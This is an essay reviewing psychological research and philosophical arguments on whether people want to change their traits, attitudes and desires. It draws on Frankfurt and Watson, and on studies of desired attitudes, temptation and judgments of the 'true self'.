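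People with "dark" traits are a harder test of whether everyone wants to be better. Psychologists usually study three of these traits together as the dark triad. *Climbing the Dark Ladder* associates narcissism with arrogance and superiority, Machiavellianism with cynicism and manipulation, and psychopathy with callousness and recklessness. The psychologist Nathan Hudson asked more than 460 students, with an average age of 20, how much they wanted to change each trait. According to *A surprising way to tamp down ugly Dark Triad personality traits*, a news release from his university, SMU, most of the students with higher scores did not want to change their narcissism or psychopathy, and most wanted to become more Machiavellian.

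On these traits, the students don't seem to want to improve morally, and they seem to want to become more Machiavellian. But the same students tended to say that they wanted to be more agreeable, which includes being kind, considerate and helpful. Hudson guesses that they do want to be nice people but also think that manipulating others is a good way to get what they want. The two wishes are less contradictory than they look on a questionnaire, because a person can want to be kinder to his friends and more cunning with his competitors. Hudson also did not assess the students clinically, and a high score on a short survey is not enough to show that a student is a psychopath.

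Adults give similarly mixed answers about antagonism, a broader trait that includes being manipulative, deceitful and grandiose. Sleep, Lynam and Miller surveyed 497 American adults, about half of whom screened positive for a personality disorder. About 23% wanted to be more antagonistic, while only 8% wanted more negative emotion (Dolan, 2021, *New psychology research suggests people have more insight into their personality impairments*). One participant said that this side of their personality had sometimes damaged relationships, but that aggression and self-promotion often led to promotions and new accounts at work.

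These figures don't show that people who are already antagonistic want to become worse. The 23% is a share of everyone surveyed, and some of that group may have been timid people who wanted to be less of a pushover, since participants saw standing up for oneself as one benefit of antagonism. Dolan also reports that people with more pronounced disordered traits were generally more interested in changing, although the changes people wanted most were to be less withdrawn and less prone to negative emotion. A 2025 review, *Do people want to change antagonistic personality traits*, concludes that the desire to change is consistently weaker for agreeableness and openness than for the other three Big Five traits.

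### Why the wish is weak

*What's In It for Me?* (Sun and Berman, 2025) is the most direct test of why people give moral traits a low priority. Its four studies, with 966 participants and an analysis plan published in advance, supported two explanations: people think they are already highly moral, and they expect other improvements to do more for their happiness and goals. Participants did not see moral traits as harder to change, so perceived difficulty does not explain the low priority.

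There is plenty of other evidence that people think well of their own morals. *The Illusion of Moral Superiority* cites a survey of 187,957 people in 11 European countries, who thought that words like "honest" and "faithful" described them better than words like "clever" and "wise". Stanley and De Brigard (2019) describe two habits of memory that help sustain this opinion. People tend to forget the details of their wrongdoing but not of their good deeds. When they remember the wrongdoing, they compare what they did recently with what they did long ago and conclude that they have improved. A person who believes she has already become more honest has less reason to make greater honesty a goal.

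This explanation is consistent with Sun and Goodwin's finding that people want moral change less even after one controls for how moral they think they are. Two people can give themselves the same score and disagree about whether it is good enough, and one person can score two traits equally but be satisfied with only one. Ruth might give herself 4 out of 5 for both honesty and calmness, think her honesty is good enough, and still want to be calmer. In London Business School's *What's in it for me?*, an article about the 2025 research, Berman says people think it is very bad to fall below a certain level of morality but don't feel obliged to rise above it. If he is right, people don't aim to be more honest than they think they have to be.

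The other explanation, about personal gain, is compatible with people expecting to benefit from becoming more moral. According to Beautiful Minds' *Why is the Self-Help Industry so Self-Focused?*, participants thought that becoming more compassionate, honest or moral would make them happier, but that other changes would make them happier still. In their first study, Sun and Berman defined morality in a way that included self-sacrifice, which might have put people off. They removed this from the next study, and moral traits still came out as less useful to the person.

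People also wanted to be more intelligent, efficient and organized. They did not think they were particularly bad at these things or that improving would make them much happier, but they expected these traits to help them reach their goals. Those goals differed from person to person. *People Prioritize Well-Being Over Morality in the Context of Self-Improvement*, an earlier draft of the same research, reports that a trait's expected effect on an outcome better predicted whether people wanted the trait when they cared about that outcome. For instance, someone who wants higher status tends to want the traits he thinks will bring it.

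In three lines of research, people tended to want the changes they expected to benefit from. Gander and Wagner's second sample rated how good each strength was for a person's well-being, and these ratings predicted the wish to change better than the strength's moral value, popularity or average level did. Sun and colleagues found the same kind of link among moral improvements. All of this evidence is correlational, so the wish could also cause the expectation. For example, a woman who badly wants to be more outgoing may persuade herself that it would make her happy.

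A third explanation is that people don't want to change their moral traits because they see them as who they are. Heiphetz, Strohminger and Young (2017) report that people think someone would change more if their moral traits changed than if their shyness, memories or preferences did. Becoming more moral might therefore feel like becoming somebody else. Sun and Berman tested a version of this idea by asking how much improving one trait would change others. People might avoid changing a trait that affects many others because doing so would alter too much of them. Or they might prefer to change such a trait because the other changes could be welcome too, as when becoming less anxious also makes someone more sociable. Neither possibility explained why people gave moral traits a low priority.

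That test covers only one sense in which a trait can be central to a person, but the explanation has another problem. Molouki and Bartels (2016) found that people see improvements as less of a threat to being the same person than changes for the worse. Most people would presumably regard becoming more honest as an improvement, so they should not worry much that it would make them a different person.

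Identity may matter less directly, by making it unpleasant to admit that one could improve. Berman points out that admitting one isn't as moral as one should be requires re-evaluating one's life, while admitting to being disorganized does not. Leach and Iyer (2023), in *Moral Improvement of Self, Social Relations, and Society*, similarly argue that the wish to see oneself as moral can overpower the wish to become more moral. If so, people believe they are good enough already partly because they are attached to being good, which makes the third explanation part of the first.

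Leach and Iyer also give two reasons to think that people's weak wish to become more moral is not fixed by human nature. Most of the evidence comes from Western countries, and they cite research suggesting that people in Japan are more self-critical, which may make it easier to notice what needs improving. They also cite evidence that people want critical feedback more than their potential critics realise. Friends who keep quiet out of politeness may be part of the reason someone like Ruth has never thought about her honesty.

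People may also be mistaken about what they would gain. Psyche's *Are morally good people any happier or sadder than others?* describes research in which people close to American undergraduates rated the students' moral character, and Chinese engineers rated their teammates'. Those rated as more moral reported more meaning in their lives and, in most of the samples, more happiness. This doesn't show that becoming more moral makes people happier, since happy people may find it easier to be kind. It is also compatible with the belief of Sun and Berman's participants that other changes would help them more. That belief is quite likely to be true for someone like Ruth, who lies awake before meetings.

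## Wanting to have different desires and attitudes

Ruth's wish that she felt like going to the gym is about a motive, and researchers who study change goals mostly don't ask about such wishes. The closest thing to a body of evidence is about attitudes, meaning how favourably or unfavourably a person regards something. A desired attitude is the one a person would like to hold, as opposed to the one they hold. Wheeler and DeMarree (2019), in *Prevalence, antecedents and consequences of actual‒desired attitude discrepancies*, say research on desired attitudes is still in its early stages, although they and a few colleagues have studied them for years.

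### Attitudes people would rather have

DeMarree, Clark and colleagues (2017), in *On the pursuit of desired attitudes*, connect the idea to Frankfurt and treat a desired attitude as much the same as a second-order desire. Their examples include a dieter who wants to like cheesecake less and a student who wants to enjoy studying more. The match isn't exact, because a person can approve of something without feeling like doing it. Ruth might rate exercise 8 out of 9 on a scale from negative to positive, say that this is just the attitude she wants, and still stay at home.

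There are two ways to measure the gap between actual and desired attitudes, and DeMarree, Wheeler and colleagues (2014) used both in *Wanting other attitudes*. In the first, people rate their attitude, say whether it is the one they would like to have, and if not, say in which direction and by how much they would change it. In the second, they rate three attitudes from −4 to +4: the one they have, the one they would ideally like, and the one they feel they ought to have. The researchers usually average the last two ratings to get the desired attitude. In both versions, participants are told that some people have no gap, so that nobody feels obliged to report one.

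DeMarree and colleagues gave the three-rating version to 105 students at Ohio State University.

| Topic | Share with a gap | Of those, share who wanted to be more positive |
|---|---|---|
| Themselves | 67% | 97% |
| Hillary Clinton | 63% | 62% |
| The war in Iraq | 59% | 74% |
| John McCain | 54% | 63% |
| Walmart | 54% | 30% |
| African Americans | 52% | 96% |
| Abortion | 49% | 29% |
| Gay marriage | 46% | 77% |
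| Using condoms | 44% | 76% |
| Exercising | 39% | 93% |

Across the ten topics, 53% of the students' answers showed a gap between actual and desired attitudes, and these gaps averaged about two points. In 62% of the answers with a gap, both attitudes were on the same side of neutral. Across all of Wheeler and DeMarree's samples, the share of answers with a gap ranges from 16% for nudity to 77% for exams, with a median of nearly half.

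The share of people who want a different attitude toward any single topic is a rough estimate. When DeMarree and colleagues asked two groups at Stanford the same question about exercise, half of the first group wanted a different attitude but only 29% of the second did. In each group, all but two of those people wanted to like exercise more, so the direction of the change people want is much more certain than how many people want it.

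Averaging "ideally" with "ought" also inflates the numbers a little. A man who feels he ought to like his mother-in-law, but has no wish to, is counted as having a gap. Counting only ideal attitudes lowers the 53% to 47%. The two ratings can also predict opposite intentions. When 112 students answered questions about McDonald's, those with more favourable ideal attitudes planned to eat there more often, after allowing for how much they actually liked it. Those who felt they ought to view it more favourably planned to eat there less, after allowing for the other two ratings. DeMarree and colleagues suggest that ideals are more personal, while oughts come more from other people. If that is right, only the ideal rating is good evidence of what someone wishes to be like.

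### What a gap does

People with larger gaps tend to feel more torn. In the Ohio State study, the correlation between the size of the gap and feelings of conflict, confusion and indecision averaged .33 over the ten topics, which is large by Funder and Ozer's standards. The link remained after the researchers controlled for how mixed people's reactions to a topic were. In other samples, students with larger gaps about abortion were more interested in learning about it and settling their feelings. Among people with larger gaps about exercise, attitudes were a weaker predictor of how often they intended to exercise.

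None of this shows that wanting a different attitude causes people to feel torn, so DeMarree and colleagues tried to create the wish in an experiment. They recruited 90 American adults online and gave them a short personality test. The feedback, which was partly accurate and partly vague enough to fit anyone, made the next step more believable. Participants read about the benefits of taxing junk food and gave their opinion of such a tax. The researchers then gave them made-up information, telling some that people who shared their opinion tended to be independent thinkers and good managers of their own lives, and telling the others that this was true of people with a different opinion.

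On nine-point scales, people who heard praise for the other opinion reported a larger gap between their actual and desired attitudes than the rest did (an average of 1.61 versus 0.59). The false feedback also made them feel more conflicted (3.60 versus 2.18). But the researchers estimated that the wider gap accounted for only about a fifth of this effect, and the data fitted equally well with the opposite order, in which people first feel conflicted and then want a different attitude.

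The effect on the gap may matter more for learning what people wish for. A couple of made-up sentences about strangers' character were enough to make people want a different opinion about a tax, so some of the wishes reported in these studies may have equally shallow origins.

Such wishes also seem to affect how people judge evidence. In the 2017 research, 163 students read about two studies of the death penalty, one concluding that it deters murder and the other that it doesn't. Students who wanted to be more favourable to the death penalty thought better of the study that supported it, even allowing for their actual attitudes, but only if they were strongly committed to the attitude they wanted. But actual and desired attitudes correlated at .84, so their effects are hard to tell apart.

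Coffee is a better test for separating liking something from wanting to like it, because the two should lead people to do different things. DeMarree and colleagues offered 168 students a cup of coffee and let them order sugar, sweetener and cream. Students who liked coffee ordered fewer additions. Those who wanted to like it more ordered more, especially if they were committed to that desire, presumably to make the coffee easier to like. The analysis leaves out a few students who ordered more than five additions (some had complained that the coffee was much too sweet), and with everyone included the result is weak enough to be chance.

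Wanting a different attitude may be enough to change it, without new evidence or other help. Vaughan-Johnston, Fabrigar and colleagues (2023), in *Desired attitudes guide actual attitude change*, had 324 Canadian and 700 American students read an interview with an invented politician. The students then learned that her politics either matched or opposed their own, and rated how much they liked her and how much they wanted to like her. After that, they only reread their own earlier thoughts about her and rated her again. Their opinions had moved slightly towards the ones they wanted (correlations of .12 and .07, after allowing for their earlier opinions). In the American sample, the effect disappeared when the researchers removed the students who had failed or skipped an attention check, who made up over a third of that sample.

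If people can talk themselves into an attitude this way, holding the attitude they once wished for doesn't show that they found good reasons for it. A student who wanted to support the death penalty and judged the evidence in its favour generously may later support it wholeheartedly.

Many gaps between people's actual and desired attitudes still last, often because the thing they want to feel differently about doesn't change. A person who hates the taste of broccoli can't wish the taste away. In Smith (2017), *What Do We Really Want?*, Wheeler gives the example of people who wish they liked their jobs more and try to make them more bearable, "but maybe your job really is bad". He also gives acquired tastes, such as peaty whisky, as cases where people succeed. According to the University at Buffalo's *Motivated Attitude Change*, DeMarree's laboratory is still studying when people try to close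 the gap and when they leave it alone.

### What people want at random moments

Experience sampling records whatever desires people happen to have, whereas in the attitude studies the researcher picks the topic. In *Everyday Temptations*, Hofmann, Baumeister and colleagues (2012) had 205 adults spend a week carrying a device that signalled at random seven times a day. Each time, people reported any desire they had felt in the last half hour, how strong it was, whether it conflicted with a personal goal, whether they had tried to resist it and whether they had acted on it. They reported 7,827 desires in total.

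*Taking the New Year's Resolution Test seriously* (Grubiak, Isoni and colleagues, 2022) summarises how often people resisted their desires. Out of every 100 desires, about 47 conflicted with a goal. People tried to resist 42, gave in to about 7 of those, and successfully resisted the other 35. A later study by Delaney and Lades, in which 142 people reconstructed the previous day from memory, found more conflict and less successful resistance. In that study, 69% of desires conflicted with a goal, people tried to resist 56% of those, and about a third of their attempts failed.

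People didn't try to resist the remaining 44% of the conflicted desires in that study, even though they knew these desires were at odds with one of their goals. Some may have given up in advance. Others may have thought that, on this occasion, eating the biscuit was worth more than keeping to the diet, so giving in wasn't a failure of self-control.

Conflict over a desire also doesn't show that people would rather not have it. Sleep is the clearest example. The supplement to Hofmann, Vohs and Baumeister (2012), *What People Desire, Feel Conflicted About, and Try to Resist*, reports that people resisted 61% of their desires for sleep and 44% of their desires to eat, and that desires for sleep caused about twice as much conflict as desires to eat. UChicago News' *Study finds lure of entertainment, work hard for people to resist* reports that sleep and leisure were the most problematic desires.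 But hardly anyone who fights off sleep in a meeting wants to be rid of the desire for sleep. Ruth might well fight sleepiness at her desk at three in the afternoon and long for it at midnight, because she wants it to come at the right time.

These studies can't pick out unwanted desires because of how their questions are worded. Kräplin, Joshanloo and colleagues (2024), in *No evidence for a reciprocal relationship between daily self-control failures*, used a similar procedure with young adults in Dresden and printed their questions in full. To identify conflict, they asked people "were you aware of any reason why you should not enact the desire?" People can have a reason not to act on a desire and still be glad they have it. For example, a man with a train to catch has a reason not to finish his novel, but he may be delighted that he wants to finish it.

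The questionnaire can also miss cases where people wish their desires were different. Someone with a free hour may have no reason not to spend it on celebrity gossip and feel no conflict about doing so, yet wish she were the kind of person who would rather read history. Her desire would count as unproblematic on the questionnaire.

People's attempts to resist a desire are not a reliable sign of what they want for themselves either. In Hofmann's data, people were more likely to resist strongly conflicted desires when others were around. The presence of others did not significantly change how strong their desires were or how much conflict they felt, so it seems to have affected only whether they resisted.

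The missing question, whether people are glad to want what they want, would be easy to ask. *The Qwantify app dataset* (Wilson-Mendenhall, Condon and colleagues, 2022) contains answers that 620 people gave to phone alerts during their daily lives. They reported in their own words what they wanted most, how intensely they wanted it and how they wanted to feel, along with a dozen other things about their mood and surroundings. The fifteen questions did not include this one. Adding it would have produced thousands of reports of second-order desires, recorded while the first-order ones were still fresh.

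### Keeping resolutions and breaking them

In *Nudge* (2008), the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein use New Year's resolutions as a quick test of what people really want. They point out that nobody vows to smoke more or eat more doughnuts, and they take this to show that people would welcome some help with self-control.

Grubiak and colleagues showed 240 British adults 32 statements about food, exercise and temptation, and asked how well they recognised themselves in each, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely well). Half the statements favoured self-control and half favoured spontaneity, by which the researchers mean leaving oneself room to respond to things as they come up. The sample was not nationally representative.

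| Statement | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| "I wish I took more exercise" | 5.2 |
| "I ought to limit my screen time" | 5.0 |
| "I wish I felt less bad about lazing around" | 4.3 |
| "I wish I cared less about being in good shape" | 3.6 |
| "In life it's important to be able to resist temptation" | 4.8 |
| "There's no harm in occasionally taking a break from an exercise routine" | 5.4 |

On the 24 statements about everyday life, a sizeable majority of people leaned towards self-control and a large minority towards spontaneity. The average was only slightly towards self-control, at 4.17 on a scale where 4 is an even balance. On the eight statements about what matters in life, people leaned slightly towards spontaneity. Most agreed both that it is important to make plans and stick to them and that there is no harm in an occasional treat.

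Grubiak and colleagues conclude that people favoured spontaneity about as often and as strongly as self-control. For wishes, this slightly overstates the support for spontaneity, since average agreement was 4.3 for the eight wishes for more self-control and about 3.7 for the eight wishes for less. Even so, the New Year's test looks weak. It assumes that people lean towards self-control, but a large minority didn't, and those who did could want to exercise more without objecting to the days they skipped it.

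The answers were fairly steady. Before seeing the statements, half the participants had described a memorable meal and the other half a healthy effort they were proud of. Grubiak and colleagues found no firm evidence that this changed people's judgements, although people may answer differently with a good dinner in front of them than after remembering one. People who thought their diets were healthier than average had less desire for more self-control, which resembles the compensatory pattern for traits.

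All eight wishes for self-control are about behaviour, such as eating more fruit, using the lift less and sitting around less. Ruth would agree that she wishes she took more exercise, but so would a woman who already longs to exercise and has no childcare. Most of the wishes for spontaneity are about feelings and concerns, such as feeling less guilt, worrying less about one's weight or caring less about being in shape. Wishing to care less about being in shape is a second-order desire, but it is a wish to weaken the motive that resolutions depend on. The survey is therefore better evidence of what people wish they did than of what they wish they wanted, and the motives it does cover are mostly ones that make people feel bad about enjoying themselves.

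Giving in to temptation may be compatible with self-control. *Beyond Resistance* (Wenzel, 2026) proposes that people with a lot of self-control may also be good at recognising when it is safe, and even beneficial, to indulge.

### The workaholic who wishes to care less

One psychological account distinguishes the two levels of desire by how people form them. On this view, first-order preferences are reflexive, while second-order preferences come from reflection that draws on a person's values and beliefs. For example, a man may want to spend his pay as soon as it arrives but, when he thinks it over, wish that he preferred to save.

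The reflex doesn't have to be a bodily appetite. A workaholic always wants to work, probably because he valued hard work for so long that it became automatic. This account is better than treating every first-order desire as a craving, because cravings for cigarettes and drink, the usual examples, aren't typical of daily life. *What People Desire, Feel Conflicted About, and Try to Resist* reports that desires for tobacco and alcohol were the weakest on average. According to Grubiak and colleagues' summary, the desires that Hofmann's participants most often failed to resist were to use media and to work.

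Suppose the workaholic wishes he cared less about work. The account handles the simplest version well, in which he reaches for his laptop on Saturday morning without thinking but, when he does think about it, would rather not want to work.

But it also predicts that reflexes favour immediate satisfaction and reflection favours long-term goals. Here it is nearly the reverse, because his reflex serves his career and on reflection he wants a free Saturday. Where other people are involved, it predicts that the reflex is selfish and reflection takes account of them. If he is a hospital doctor who can't stop thinking about his patients, this is reversed too, because his reflex is to think of others and his wish is for time to himself.

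A deeper difficulty is that the wish to change a desire might not come from reflection. Imagine two such doctors. One has thought for months about how little she sees her children, and has concluded that her job matters too much to her. The other thought hard about medicine years ago, decided it was worth the sacrifices, and still believes it. One bad day he wishes he didn't care, but by the next day he has forgotten about it. Both have a second-order desire in Frankfurt's sense, but only hers came from reflection. His was a passing reaction against a devotion to work that he had thought through.

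A defender of the account could reply that his wish isn't a real second-order preference because he didn't reflect. That would save the account by definition, but then researchers couldn't assume that a wish is reflective just because it is about a desire. They would have to find out how the person came to have it.

Two of the studies of desired attitudes help a little, because they asked how committed people were to the attitude they wanted. On a nine-point scale, average commitment was 5.5 for the death penalty and 5.0 for coffee, both close to the middle, so many of these wishes were apparently rather half-hearted. The doctor who had a bad Thursday would presumably report low commitment by the weekend, but even strong commitment wouldn't prove that someone had thought the wish through.

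### Wishing for different values

The first doctor may wish not only that she felt like doing her job less often, but also that she thought it mattered less. If so, she wants a different value as well as a different desire. Some of the attitude studies come close to measuring this kind of wish, since they include moral questions. About half of the Ohio State students wanted a different attitude to abortion, and nearly as many wanted a different attitude to gay marriage.

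However, people can want a different attitude on a moral question without wanting different values. Almost all the students whose actual and desired attitudes toward African Americans differed wanted to feel more positive. The most natural explanation is that they already believed in treating people equally and wanted their feelings to match that belief. Wheeler and DeMarree list values among the sources of desired attitudes, along with the groups and roles people identify with. A parent may want to enjoy piano recitals because she already cares about being a good parent.

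Loyalty similarly affected how much people wanted to like the politician in Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues' study. Among Canadian students with strong political views, those who learned that she shared their politics wanted to like her about 1.6 points more on a nine-point scale than those who learned that she opposed them, after adjusting for how much they actually liked her. In the American sample the difference was only about 0.3 points, and in both countries it was smaller among moderates. The students held their political views before they heard of her, and those views influenced how much they wanted to like her.

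A liberal Catholic is harder to understand in these terms. Wheeler and DeMarree use her to explain why some gaps between actual and desired attitudes never close. Whatever she thinks about abortion, either her politics or her religion gives her a reason to think something else. She can't work out which attitude she wants from her values, because they conflict. She would first have to say whether she would rather be guided by her politics or her religion, and a rating scale for abortion doesn't measure that. If she would ideally like to be at +4 but feels she ought to be at −4, researchers usually average the two and record that she wants to be neutral.

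## Whether the reflective wish speaks for the person

Suppose Ruth has thought it over carefully and really would prefer to feel like exercising. Someone who wants to act on her behalf, whether a friend, a doctor or an AI, might reason like this:

1. A person can reject one of her own desires on reflection.
2. When she does, her reflective view is more fully hers than the desire is.
3. Whoever acts for a person should follow what is most fully hers.
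4. So whoever acts for her should follow her reflective view.

The argument seems convincing for someone like Frankfurt's unwilling addict, because almost everyone sides with his wish to be rid of the craving. It seems less convincing for other desires.

### Whether people reject their own desires

The first premise is hard to deny. *Free Agency* (Watson, 1975) describes a squash player who is losing badly and wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet, even though he sees nothing good in doing so. Watson thinks a lasting desire can be like this too, and imagines a man who believes his sexual inclinations are the work of the devil. This man thinks he would lose nothing by being celibate, whereas someone who chooses celibacy because it suits him better may still think he is giving something up.

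A sceptic could describe Ruth's case without mentioning reflection. Perhaps she just has two conflicting wants, one that mostly affects what she says and one that mostly affects what she does, so she complains about never exercising but stays on the sofa. This doesn't refute the premise, since she may have good reasons for complaining. But it is a problem for surveys, because a researcher who only asks Ruth questions will mostly learn about the want that affects what she says.

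### Why stop at the second order?

The second premise is more doubtful. Frankfurt thinks a desire is more truly someone's own if she has a second-order volition in its favour. Watson objects that a second-order volition is only another desire, so it just adds one more desire to the conflict. If Ruth's desire to exercise is hers because she wants to have it, we can ask what makes that second desire hers. A third-order desire would raise the same question. She might also not care which of her second-order desires wins, and then she would be a wanton about those desires.

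Frankfurt anticipated this objection and replied that a person can end the series by identifying "decisively" with one of her first-order desires, which leaves no further question at any higher level. Watson thinks that either this stopping point is arbitrary, because she has merely refused to go any higher, or Frankfurt is admitting that commitment is what matters. If commitment is what matters, Ruth can commit herself directly to exercising on Tuesdays, without having any desire about her desires.

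Watson looks instead at what people value. On his account, a person's values are the principles and ends that she would say, when calm and not deceiving herself, make for a good and defensible life. People usually start by asking what is worth doing, rather than which of their desires they want to act on. If Ruth decides that exercise is worth doing, her reasons for thinking so are also reasons to wish she felt like it. Her wish then matters because of the judgement behind it. Appealing to values also stops the regress, because she can reject some of her values only on the basis of others, and so can't step back from all of them at once.

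If Watson is right, researchers would learn more by asking Ruth what she thinks is worth doing, and why, than by asking what she wishes she wanted. Her answers could still mislead them, because upbringing can affect what someone says is worthwhile, and a strong desire can do so temporarily. Watson describes a person who learned to think divorce is wicked and still feels averse to it, though she no longer sees any reason to stay married. She may sound as if she is stating her values, but Watson thinks her aversion, like hunger, is not a judgement.

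There is also the question of how much a second-order preference should count when someone decides what to do. One view is that it overrides first-order preferences, and a weaker view is that it adds weight to the ones it favours. A third view, which seems better than either, puts all of a person's preferences into a single ranking. Suppose Ruth ranks the ways her Tuesday could go, from best to worst:

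1. She goes to the gym and feels like going.
2. She stays at home and feels like staying.
3. She goes to the gym but would rather stay at home.
4. She stays at home but would rather go to the gym.

She ranks the first option above the second because of her second-order preference. But this Tuesday she feels like staying at home, so only the second and third options are open to her, and she prefers the second. Her wish gives her no reason to drag herself to the gym, but it does give her a reason to try something that might change how she feels, such as a class she could come to enjoy.

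Ruth might object that her health matters more than her comfort, and that she would rather go reluctantly than stay at home happily. In that case she should go because she values her health more, not because she wishes she had different feelings. The single ranking also allows for people who should drop their second-order wish. A man who loves trashy thrillers and wishes he didn't, for example, may decide that the wish is only making his evenings worse.

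### The addict and the closeted man

The reason behind a wish can matter more than its order. A woman addicted to heroin may want to stop wanting it, and a closeted gay man who grew up believing that homosexuality is wrong may want to stop desiring men. The second premise implies that each wish is more fully the person's own than the strong desire it opposes. Many people would agree about the woman but not about the man.

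The woman wants to lose her craving because it keeps her from other things she wants, such as her health and a job. If heroin didn't interfere with these, she would probably mind wanting it much less. The man's wish depends on a false belief about right and wrong. Without that belief, he would lose the wish and still desire men. He may most want to do the right thing, but he is mistaken about what that is.

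One could repair the second premise by saying that a person's reflective view is more fully their own only if it would survive correcting their false beliefs. This gives the right answer in both cases, but it is hard to apply, partly because the man might have another reason for his wish. If there are hardly any gay men where he lives and he can't afford to move, he might wish he were attracted to women just because he would like a partner. That wish could survive even if he came to think there was nothing wrong with being gay.

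It may also be unclear which side of him is the reflective one. He might feel immediate disgust at the thought of sex with men, and wish on reflection that he didn't. And somebody has to decide which of his beliefs are false. A friend who shares his view of homosexuality could apply the same test and conclude that he should get his wish.

Watson's account only partly helps. If the man no longer believes homosexuality is wrong but still feels guilty, his guilt, like the aversion to divorce, doesn't represent his values. But if he sincerely believes it is wrong, that belief is part of his values, even though it is false.

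Colburn (2015), in *Authenticity and the Third-Person Perspective*, looks instead at where a preference comes from, and proposes that it is authentic if it has no covert explanation, roughly, one hidden from the person. This test applies to desires of any order. It would probably rule out the wish for a different opinion about the junk-food tax, since the people who had it didn't know researchers had made up the flattering information behind it. But the closeted man may know that he got his views from his parents and his church, and still agree with them.

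Perhaps neither side of such a conflict is more fully the person's own. The Dish's *The True Self* (2011) quotes an exchange about Mark Pierpont, who was devoted to the ex-gay movement. The philosopher Joshua Knobe had suggested that people's views about Pierpont's true self depend on whether they think a gay life is valuable. The writer Noah Millman replied that Pierpont himself would probably say that the real him is the one in conflict, and wrote of the desires and the repression that "they both come from him."

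### Where observers place the true self

Knobe (2024) has since argued, in *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters*, that second-order desires have nothing to do with why people side with the unwilling addict. He compares three versions of a story about a woman called Sandra.

| What Sandra feels drawn to do | What she wishes | Where most people place her true self, according to Knobe |
|---|---|---|
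| Use heroin | To stop craving it | With her wish |
| Avoid heroin | To lose her aversion, so that she can fit in with her friends | With her aversion |
| Study major A | To stop wanting A and focus on major B | With her desire to study A |

Knobe thinks this is because people believe the true self draws a person towards what is good. In the heroin stories, they think Sandra's true self is against using heroin, whatever she herself wishes. The third story is meant to be a fairer test, because neither major is better than the other. Knobe thinks people side with the unreflective urge in that story. The essay gives no data of its own, but other studies have tested parts of the argument.

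Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) ran the original experiments. Lee and Feldman repeated two of them with 803 Americans in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*. They collected their data only after reviewers had accepted their study plan, according to Chambers (2025) in *Successfully replicating positive evaluations of our "true selves"*.

In the first experiment, participants read about twelve people who had changed. Four had become morally better, four had become morally worse, and four had changed in a neutral way, such as in whether they preferred cats or dogs. Participants said whether each change came from the person's true self, from a "surface self" made up of things learned from others, or from neither. On average, they attributed 2.72 of the four good changes to the true self, compared with 2.14 of the bad changes and 1.46 of the neutral ones. The gap was larger in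 the story about alcoholism, where about 65% chose the true self when the person changed for the better and 35% when the person changed for the worse.

People don't think the true self is entirely good, since they said more than half of the bad changes came from it. In one story, they even attributed the bad change to the true self more often than the good one. When a boss changed for the worse, 59% said the change came from the true self, compared with 44% when a boss changed for the better.

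The second experiment used changes that liberals and conservatives would judge differently, such as a sexist person coming to believe in equality or an atheist becoming religious. Participants rated, on a scale from 1 to 9, how much the person's true self had emerged.

| Participants | Average rating of liberal changes | Average rating of conservative changes |
|---|---|---|
| 414 liberals | 6.11 | 4.89 |
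| 218 conservatives | 5.57 | 6.63 |

These stories describe people who changed, but not whether anyone rejected a desire on reflection. *Consistent Belief in a Good True Self in Misanthropes*, by De Freitas, Sarkissian and colleagues, describes an earlier study that comes closer to the case of the closeted man. Participants read about a man who believed homosexuality was wrong but wanted to sleep with other men. Liberals were more likely to say that the desire belonged to his true self, and conservatives were more likely to say that the belief did.

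De Freitas and colleagues found the general tendency to see the true self as good even in people with a low opinion of humanity, and in samples from Russia, Singapore and Colombia as well as the United States.

The evidence for Knobe's claim about neutral cases is weaker. The supplement to *The Head, Heart, and Soul* reports a study in which 1,199 people read about conflicts between a person's "gut" and "head". Some conflicts were about neutral acts, such as buying a sandwich, and others about bad ones, such as stealing one. Participants rated how strongly the person truly preferred to do the act.

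The average rating was 3.44 when the gut favoured the act and 3.18 when the head did, a small difference (*d* = 0.18). The average differed far more between neutral acts (3.98) and bad ones (2.63; *d* = 0.91). The gap between gut and head nearly disappeared when the option the gut favoured came first (*d* = 0.06). When participants explained their answers about neutral acts, 54.5% cited the gut and 42.5% the head, a difference that could be due to chance.

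Participants' explanations for the bad acts fit Knobe's view better. When the gut favoured the bad act, 51% said that the head revealed the person's true preference and 15% said the gut did. When the head favoured the bad act, 46% said the gut and 15% said the head. But when researchers asked another 200 people what generally reveals a true preference in moral decisions, 56% chose the gut, 30% chose careful thought and only 11.5% chose whatever is good or right. People may therefore rely on their own moral views to judge what someone truly prefers, without realising it.

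A conflict between gut and head is also not quite the same as a conflict between a first-order and a second-order desire. Someone who thinks he should buy the cheaper sandwich, despite his gut preference for another, doesn't necessarily wish that he wanted the cheaper one more.

Other studies suggest that the answer may depend on whose act is being judged and on the judge's culture. *Authentic for Thee But Not for Me* found that people see impulsive acts as more authentic than self-controlled ones, especially in others. In an experiment designed to reduce the influence of how positive the behaviour was, people saw impulsive acts as more authentic only in others. Oktar's *Deciding to be authentic* proposes that people favour intuition for some decisions because they care about being authentic. But some evidence suggests that people in Eastern cultures think deliberate choices reflect the true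 self better, so the preference for intuition may be partly Western.

So the example of the addict supports the second premise much less than it first seemed to. People side with her wish at least partly because they think heroin is bad, and they might side against her addiction even if she had no wish about it. But the experiments don't show that the premise is false, because a philosopher who says that a reflective view is "more fully hers" may not mean what most people mean by a true self.

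### Pills that would change who someone is

People are also reluctant to change some traits because they see them as part of who they are. *Preferences for Enhancement Pharmaceuticals* (Riis, Simmons and Goodwin, 2008) reports four studies of whether healthy young people would take drugs to improve their abilities and traits. Participants were much less willing to enhance traits they saw as fundamental to the self, such as social comfort, than less fundamental ones, such as concentration. Mind Hacks' *Fearing pharmaceutical modifications* (2008) lists reflexes, rote memory and wakefulness among the least fundamental.

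Overcoming Bias' *Improved Cores Unwanted* takes the pill studies to show that the more people see a trait as part of their identity, the less they want to improve it, and that few want more empathy or self-confidence. This seems to conflict with the surveys of change goals, in which many people want to be less anxious or more sociable. But people who refuse a pill to improve a trait may still want to improve it.

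*Wanting to Improve (but not artificially)* (Philosophy, et cetera, 2009) points out that the first study let people say, for each trait, that they would take a pill to get better at it, that they wished they were better but would not take a pill, or that they did not wish to be better. Only 25% of the reluctance to take a pill came from people who did not wish to be better. Fear of changing "who I fundamentally am" accounted for 40%, and this fear was closely related to how fundamental people thought the trait was.

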